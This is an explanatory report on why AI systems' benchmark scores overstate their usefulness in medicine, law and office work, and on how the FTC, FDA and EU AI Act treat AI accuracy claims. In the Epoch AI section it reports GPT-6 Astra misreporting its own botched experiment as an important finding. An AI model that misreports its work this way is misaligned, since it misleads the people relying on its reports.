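In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 British adults what they would do about a medical problem if it came up at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

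The researchers, most of them at Oxford, randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group produced 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which worked without a chatbot, chose the best response about as often as the chatbot users but was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, roughly 47% of the control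 group did.

#### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could check whether the model had ever mentioned a relevant condition.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

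On average, a relevant condition appeared in 95 of 100 direct tests, 69 of 100 conversations and at most 34 of 100 final answers. Participants therefore lost more right answers after the model gave them than were lost between the direct tests and the conversations.

The first loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

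The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number. In two others, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in almost the same words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

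The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

#### Two tests that failed to predict it

Developers usually test a model's medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions from the MedQA benchmark that matched their scenarios. For several combinations of model and scenario, the model got more than 80% of the matching questions right while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The models' scores on the questions were largely unrelated to how well their users did.

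The researchers also replaced the participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than people did, so a developer who used simulated patients to find the dangerous scenarios would have identified the wrong ones.

The study has limits. Participants were healthy people acting out a written description for £2.25. A person in real pain might try much harder to explain it, or might be too upset to explain it well. Participants used the three models between August and October 2024, and developers had replaced all of them by the time *Nature Medicine* published the study in February 2026.

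Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. Either loss could shrink, since a model that asks more questions would recover some of the missing information, and one that gives a clear recommendation would leave users with less to choose from. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a chatbot of late 2026, but the study remains good evidence that a model's score alone doesn't predict how well people will do with it.

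Even people with medical training can perform worse with an AI system than the system does alone. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. In another, doctors who used a language model solved diagnostic problems only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than the doctors who used it.

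### Microsoft's simulated cases

A system that asks its own questions might avoid some of these problems. Microsoft built one called MAI-DxO, and *Science* published its test results on 22 October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist doctors. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

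In Microsoft's test, the system or the doctor started with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, whereas an exam question supplies all the facts at once. A separate program held the case file and supplied findings on request.

MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play five doctors, according to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third argues against whatever the others favour. The remaining two watch the costs and check the work.

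The article describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered several tests for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation that combined several factors. MAI-DxO ordered a vitamin C test because the patient had had stomach-bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit, and it diagnosed scurvy.

#### A fairer comparison than in 2025

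Microsoft had tested an earlier version on the same 304 journal cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it solved up to 85% of them, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors, which puts the doctors at about 20%. But those doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 study, the doctors could look things up and scored 36%. The system's score hardly changed, so its lead fell from about 65 percentage points to 47. Access to reference materials probably explains much of that fall, though some may reflect a different group of doctors.

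The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked in 2025 whether the system was good at diagnosing rare diseases but not common ones. The emergency cases give a partial answer, since the system's lead on them was smaller but still large, at 33 points.

The comparison with doctors on hard cases still favors the system in one respect. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams of specialists would normally handle such patients, and the study didn't include any. The same article reports that most of the improvement came from better underlying models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of roles added to it. A hospital that already uses one of those models would therefore gain less from MAI-DxO than the comparison suggests.

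The doctors' 47% on typical emergency cases probably understates their accuracy in practice, since generalists who misdiagnosed more than half of their ordinary patients would soon be noticed. The format may have held them back, because they couldn't see or examine anybody, or some records may have supported more than one reasonable diagnosis. Emergency doctors also often have to decide only whether a patient can safely go home, and can leave the exact diagnosis for later.

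#### What the simulation leaves out

The program simulating the patient worked from a case file and answered in orderly medical language. Real patients may forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or hide how much they drink. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. Although they studied a different task with older models, a hospital has no good reason to assume that the 83% result would hold for its own patients.

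Every journal case also has a disease to find, whereas many people who visit a clinic have nothing serious. A system that always looks for an unusual disease such as scurvy could send them for needless tests, and evaluating it on journal cases can't show how often that would happen.

International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO chose tests with lower estimated costs than the doctors did. Those estimates come from the same simulation. The simulation also did not establish what would have happened to the patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft plans a study at an American medical centre in which real patients will talk to the system directly.

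### Two studies in live care

GPT-4o gave Bean's participants little help, but it did better when clinicians used it. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, published the Kenyan study that OpenAI later cited to hospitals. Their assistant read the clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a possible serious mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

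In this study, a trained person examined the patients and wrote the notes, and the model only looked for mistakes, so patients didn't have to explain anything to it. The clinician had to respond to one specific warning, which is easier than choosing from a list of possible diseases.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI helped to test its own model. The reviewers worked from written records, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make their care look better than it was. The researchers found no clear difference in how patients said they were feeling afterwards.

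MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a system in which AI decided which images needed a second reader. In results published in 2025, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, which was almost the same size. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading. The software was built for mammograms and had no reputation from another field. Its input was always the same kind of image, so it avoided most of the problems in Bean's conversations.

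### Legal research tools

Lawyers can check an AI's sources more easily than patients can. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford audited legal research tools that vendors had called free of hallucinations. They asked about 200 questions and graded the responses by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the tools' hallucination rates as 17% to 33%.

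Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and completely, while Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to more than 60%. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, which did so on 43%.

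Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI supplied reasons for the imaginary dissent. A lawyer who half remembers a case could easily make the same kind of mistake, and a bar exam wouldn't show how a tool responds to it.

The audit included more trick questions and difficult ones than a typical lawyer would ask, so the 17% figure doesn't estimate how often the tool errs in everyday use. The audit is also more than two years old, and a newer test suggests that legal AI has improved relative to lawyers. In October 2025 Vals AI, the company that had compared Harvey's product with lawyers, published results on about 200 legal research questions. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored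 69%. One of the four was ordinary ChatGPT, which did almost as well as the specialist products. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part, so the results don't show how much the tools in the Stanford audit have improved.

#### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people representing themselves still submit invented cases to judges. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with this, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. A few entries involve alleged but unconfirmed AI use.

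The list grew from 149 cases in early June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company, reported that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 in the United States. The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since then.

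Far more people now use AI tools, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases, so the increase doesn't show that the tools are getting worse. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because people haven't found many more cases from earlier years, but courts seldom go back and check old filings. The list doesn't count filings whose AI-written citations were correct, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

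Looking up whether a case exists takes about a minute, and a lawyer who skips this check risks a fine and public embarrassment. If more than two thousand people still failed to make it, buyers shouldn't count on users to make harder ones, such as reading a real case to see whether it says what the tool claims.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which bases its index of general ability on dozens of benchmarks, has also tested models on its employees' work. It has an advantage over most outside testers because it knows what it would accept from a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first full round in October 2026, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

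Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee would also have to meet. The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that meeting 65% of the requirements still means failing the task. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

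A few unmet requirements can ruin the whole result. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who checked only the arithmetic and the prose would have missed the problem.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index, so a buyer who relied on the index wouldn't have expected the 17-point difference.

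An average score of 82% can still mean that most of the work is unacceptable. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). To produce acceptable work nine times in ten, it would need to meet each requirement about 99% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a task will fail several at once, but the average still overstates success in any job where one serious flaw is enough for rejection.

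The models did best on clearly defined work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also favoured their own work over better work by humans, which is a reason not to rely on a model to judge whether its own draft is good enough.

Epoch AI is a small research organization with high standards for its publications. A firm that needs a rough chart for an internal meeting could reasonably accept work that Epoch AI would send back.

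### What each design can show

| Test | Who supplied the facts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public, from a written scenario | People without a chatbot |
| Microsoft's study | A program with the case file | Generalist doctors |
| Kenyan clinics | Clinicians, from real patients | Clinicians without the assistant |
| Stanford's legal audit | Researchers, through written questions | Other AI products |
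| Hong | Epoch AI, through its normal instructions | The standard for employees |

A hospital that wants to know whether an AI system will help its staff needs a comparison of people with and without it, as in the first and third studies. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with doctors instead. That would be the right comparison for a hospital that meant to replace its doctors, but it doesn't show whether doctors would do better with MAI-DxO.

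The legal audit and Epoch AI's test measure work against a fixed standard. They are useful for finding particular faults and much cheaper than a trial with patients, but they don't measure how often a human would have failed too. The lawyers in the Vals AI test scored only 69%, so an error rate that looks alarming by itself may be an improvement on current practice.

### Why results fall in use

When a model is less useful than its best score suggests, the problem often starts with the input. In Bean's study the users left out symptoms, and in the legal audit the questions contained false assumptions. The two studies in which AI helped were the one in Kenya, where a professional supplied the notes, and the one in Sweden, where a machine supplied the image. Two good results are too few to establish a rule, and the tasks also differed in other ways. Still, a buyer can learn a lot by asking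 who or what will supply the input.

Some information never reaches the model. A doctor can see that a patient is pale, and an Epoch AI designer knows the house style from years of practice. More context would help in some cases, but when Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, it failed to pick up the pattern and produced a cluttered graph where the human designer made a simple one.

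#### The cost of checking

AI output that needs checking can take longer to use than it saves. Let h be the hours a task takes by hand, c the hours needed to check the AI's version, and p the share of versions that are good enough. If a person redoes every rejected task from scratch, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p)h.

This is less than h only when p is greater than c/h. For a four-hour task, the AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time if checking takes one hour, and more than 75% if it takes three. Correcting a flawed draft is often quicker than starting again, which lowers the threshold. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every mistake, and the invented citations in court show that this is optimistic.

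Mathematicians can leave the checking to Lean, which brings c close to zero, but office workers have no such tool. Anthropic has measured the burden of checking on its own staff, who use Claude heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. The company's output per person has still risen, and employees have built tools to monitor the agents instead of reading everything.

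Rare errors make checking even harder, as they also do under the Pentagon's 30-day rule. A system could diagnose all 304 journal cases correctly and still make 1,000 wrong diagnoses a year in a hospital with 100,000 patients. Large studies in live care can find such errors, but only if somebody reviews enough records. Staff who have seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may also stop looking for errors.

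### Where the gap has narrowed

AI is already good enough for some work. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. In an earlier, smaller trial, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

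The best average score in Epoch AI's test also rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. That rise covers only one month, and the November figure depends heavily on one model. But anyone who rejected AI for office work because of a 2025 trial should probably test it again.

AI agents have also improved at freelance work, from a much lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects that professionals had completed for clients, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Part of the increase came from better software around the model.

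## What regulators do when the evidence comes from another field

Few laws require a company to test an AI product on real users before selling it, but American consumer law requires advertisers to have evidence for their factual claims. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law nationally, applied it to a company whose evidence came from the wrong kind of text.

### Workado's 98%

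Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold an "AI Content Detector" that classified text as written by a person or an AI. Users pasted in their writing, and the detector highlighted sentences in red, orange or green depending on how robotic they sounded. Workado aimed it mainly at marketers, students and other writers, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Complaint*, Workado advertised that its AI detector could tell human writing from text written by ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard with 98.3% accuracy. The company also said the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

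Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and had put online for anyone to use. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

The students also tested the model on academic and non-academic text and published the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. Workado never tested the detector on marketing copy. Even a small test would have exposed the problem, because a detector with 98% accuracy makes about two mistakes in 100 texts, while one with 74.5% accuracy makes about 25.

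The FTC's announcement of the case gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text, and an official compared it to a coin toss. This confuses two measures. The 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, whereas accuracy also counts the human-written texts it correctly left alone. Suppose the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. If h is the percentage of human texts that the model labelled correctly, then

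(53.2 + h) / 2 = 74.5,

so h is 95.8. A coin would wrongly accuse half of the human writers, but the model would accuse only about 4 in 100. It was still a poor tool for a marketer who wanted to know whether AI-written copy would pass as human, because it missed nearly half of such copy.

#### Why the FTC did not have to prove the true accuracy

The FTC charged Workado under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked *substantiation*, the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim about a product. The FTC therefore needed to show only that Workado lacked good evidence for the number when it published it, not how accurate the detector was on marketing copy. A later test result supporting the claim would not have excused the earlier advertisements.

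The FTC did not treat good evidence about academic abstracts as good evidence about marketing copy. Its *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explained that a model trained to classify academic content could not reach 98% accuracy "for its intended purpose".

The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC has considered the type of product, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable. A false accusation of cheating can seriously harm a student, and testing a text detector is cheap, so Workado had little excuse for lacking evidence. The requirements are less clear for other AI products. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection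 Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for AI performance were still developing and would probably require information about a model's training and testing.

#### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, bans the company from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless, at the time of each claim, it has competent and reliable evidence that is sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness. In *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities*, the news site CyberScoop interprets this as a duty to retest before every claim. The order's wording is less strict, but new AI models appear so often that a test of a detector soon stops being timely.

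The most useful provision for preventing credit transfer requires Workado to keep its documents on why the test data were "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases" and on how it avoided testing the detector on texts from its training data. A company that has to justify its test data in writing will probably notice that research abstracts are not a fair test for marketing copy.

Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement, but it paid nothing. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can lead to a fine of up to $53,088. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, but the FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. In May the FTC had said that Workado would have to post a summary of the evidence on its website, but the final order doesn't require this, so customers still can't check the evidence for themselves.

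The stakes were modest, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that advertised a diagnostic tool as 98% accurate because the model behind it had answered 98% of exam questions correctly. The order binds only Workado, and a settlement is not a court precedent, so another company could contest that reasoning before a judge.

### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay, a subscription service for consumers, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and said customers could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website displayed a quotation that compared it favourably with human lawyers and attributed it to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high-school student had written the words for a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

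The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* mainly charges that the company had no evidence that its service worked like a human lawyer. The company had never compared the two, and it had not employed or hired lawyers to check the documents and advice. Its staff had not tested most of the legal features. The service combined a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a complete and current collection of American law.

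One feature was meant to help assault victims sue in small claims court. The victim entered a short phrase describing the incident, and the feature produced a half-page letter demanding money. A model that could pass a bar exam would not have fixed this, because the exam gives candidates all the facts they need, while a lawyer has to ask when the assault happened to work out whether it is too late to sue.

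DoNotPay's main fault was that it lacked evidence; it had not advertised an accuracy figure that could be false. Some of its other claims were untrue, such as that it could find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a business's website using only the owner's email address.

DoNotPay settled without admitting the charges and agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, bans the company from claiming without good evidence that any of its online services performs "like a professional in the relevant field". The order's definition of professional services includes medicine, accounting and engineering. Under the same condition, Babylon would have needed better evidence in 2018 before saying that its advice was on par with doctors'.

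### Pieces and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company, saying that such figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending the company patients' data in real time.

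The alleged fault was a false number. It described the task the software was doing, summarizing hospital records, so the evidence did not come from another field. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In the *HIPAA Journal*, Alder quotes the company as saying that the safety of its products isn't mentioned in the settlement, which concerns only how it reported hallucinations. Pieces had sorted hallucinations by severity using a system it called independently developed, and it pointed out that the industry had no standard system.

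That reply exposes a weakness in the original claim. A product could make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 summaries and still have a severe-error rate below 1 in 100,000 if its maker defined "severe" narrowly enough. The reader also needs to know whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or words. If each summary has 20 sentences, 100,000 sentences are 5,000 summaries.

Even with a clear definition, such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

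Pieces agreed to explain what its figures mean and how it calculates them, or to hire an independent auditor, as Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, adds that the company must tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and possible misuses. Those duties last until 2029. A hospital that knows how Pieces defines a severe error can check a sample of its own summaries against that definition, which it couldn't do with the figure alone.

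### Approval for a purpose

The FTC and Texas acted after customers had bought the products. Makers of many medical devices need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. The FDA grants it for an *intended use*, which is the purpose, users and conditions the company states for the device. The company must show that the device works for that use.

In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The maker had tested it on 900 patients in primary-care clinics. The FDA authorized it only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and only for photographs from one named model of camera.

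Regulators tie approval to a purpose because a system's usefulness depends on which patients it is used on. IDx-DR caught about 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system raises 174 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 have it, the system raises about 17 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 15% are right. A clinic with the second group would be using the same software but would send most of the patients it flags to a specialist unnecessarily.

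#### How a chatbot stays outside device law

American law defines a medical device largely by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA infers the purpose from what the maker says and does, including its labels and advertisements. A chatbot offered for writing, programming and general questions is not a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their headaches. If the company advertised the same chatbot as a way to diagnose headaches, it could need the FDA's permission. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns developers that references to diseases or claims about clinical decisions can bring even low-risk software under the FDA's oversight.

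A chatbot maker that announces a mathematical proof has made no medical claim, so the FDA has no intended use to hold it to. The announcement may still persuade people to trust the chatbot with medical questions, which gives companies a reason to advertise general ability.

Software for clinicians can also be exempt from device law under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. In outline, the software must give health professionals recommendations based on medical information, without analyzing medical images or signals, and must let them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients, so a public chatbot stays outside device law only while it has no medical purpose.

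#### The FDA's 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on this exemption and on low-risk wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that Commissioner Martin Makary presented the two documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" of AI, although neither specifically mentions AI. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *Digital Health Policy*, nevertheless describes them as addressing AI "chatbots". The documents can affect chatbots without naming them because the exemption depends on what software is for, not how it works.

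The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer clinicians several options. It will now ease enforcement for certain products that recommend only one diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The change makes sense when only one treatment is appropriate, because listing inferior alternatives would not help. But the exemption assumes that doctors check the software's reasons, and a busy doctor may be more likely to accept a single answer without doing so.

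The rules for medical paperwork software are less settled. The FDA has treated some software that helps clinicians write notes as administrative support rather than as a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency's view of the full range of such tools is still unclear. A summarizer like Pieces' could therefore need no FDA approval, leaving hospitals to depend on advertising law and their own tests.

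The day after publishing the new guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) records. The document had distinguished between checking that software processes its data correctly and checking that its output is useful for the intended patients. Its withdrawal removes a clear explanation of why the two checks differ, but makers of regulated devices still can't skip the second one, because the law requires them to show that a device is safe and effective for its intended use.

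Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA has changed. Gonzalez and Newberger call the revisions more than minor and find it unusual that the agency didn't ask for public comments first. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says they add some flexibility but are not wholesale revisions. Congress created the exemption, so the FDA can change how it interprets and enforces its conditions but can't abolish them. Makary also said the agency was developing a new framework for AI, according to Nixon Peabody's *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026).

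### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the idea of a declared purpose outside medicine. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and some work for police and courts. A system that monitors students for cheating during tests is high-risk, while a detector for marketing copy is not. AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk.

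The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider describes in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider of a high-risk system must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit that purpose. The training and testing data must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

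If Workado's detector had been a high-risk system, the company could not have met these duties with results on research abstracts. However, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum, and technical standards are supposed to define that word more precisely.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European company that buys hiring software in late 2026 therefore cannot count on the seller having done the tests.

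Under the Act, a hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot for emergency triage can become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker must normally provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This puts the burden on the organization that chose the purpose, but it may also leave a hospital responsible for proving the accuracy of a model it didn't train and can't inspect.

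### The 2026 inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The inquiry is mainly about safety incidents. But the demands, about 50 pages for each company, also cover marketing materials, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

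The FTC could use those materials to compare what the companies knew about their products with what they told users. It has not publicly accused either company of exaggerating its models' abilities, and a demand for documents is not a finding that anybody broke the law.

### True headlines that imply too much

Workado and Pieces advertised specific numbers, which makes a complaint relatively easy to write. But claims about headline achievements are usually true. If a company puts a mathematical proof at the top of a web page that sells software to hospitals, readers may conclude that the software is reliable in medicine, even if every word on the page is accurate.

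American law can apply to such a page, because the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression and both of its orders cover claims made "expressly or by implication". The FTC would have to show, for example with a survey, that readers took the page as a claim about medicine. The experiments on how people generalize suggest that some readers would, but none tested an advertisement like this one.

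Vague praise is harder to challenge. The law allows "puffery", boasts that no sensible buyer would treat as fact, such as "the best coffee in town". Sam Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert falls between puffery and DoNotPay's claim to work like a human lawyer. It mentions a recognizable standard but no specific task, so it is unclear what test could prove it wrong.

Much of the persuasion also happens outside advertising. A hospital manager may read a newspaper story about an AI system's proof and conclude, without any company suggesting it, that the system can be trusted in medicine. Advertising rules cannot prevent that, and a rule that stopped companies from announcing true scientific results would do more harm than good.

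### Buyers who are supposed to know better

Advertising law gives expert buyers less protection. The FTC judges a claim by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it. A hospital committee that includes doctors and engineers should know that an exam score does not measure the error rate on a ward, so a seller could argue that the score had not misled the committee. The Texas case shows that a state may still act on behalf of hospitals when a seller's figures are doubtful.

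Large buyers can also protect themselves by demanding the test data, running a pilot or making payment depend on results, and they can use voluntary standards and purchasing guides to decide what to ask for. But MD Anderson, despite having lawyers and famous oncologists, paid its contractors whether or not they had delivered. These protections apply less to armed forces, because the EU AI Act does not cover purely military systems and the Pentagon sets its own purchasing rules.

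### The case against strict rules

Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner of the FTC and later its chairman, supported the case against DoNotPay but warned against going much further. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argued that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as any other business, and that Congress had not made the agency a general regulator of AI. He also doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would benefit the public if a computer could give accurate legal advice, or if a company honestly advertised a lesser service.

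Many people can't afford a lawyer. For them, a tool that writes a mediocre letter may be better than no letter, as long as they know the letter is mediocre.

Delay can be costly in medicine too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool will either prevent 20 serious errors a month or cause 20, and that a trial would take a year. If the tool works, waiting for the trial means 240 errors that it could have prevented. If it doesn't work and staff notice within three months, using it immediately causes only 60. Let p be the chance that it works. Using it immediately is better when

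240p > 60(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 20%. But if nobody notices the harm for the whole year, immediate use is better only when p is above 50%.

The argument for speed is much stronger for scheduling software than for software that looks for cancer, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, and by then doctors may not connect it with the software.

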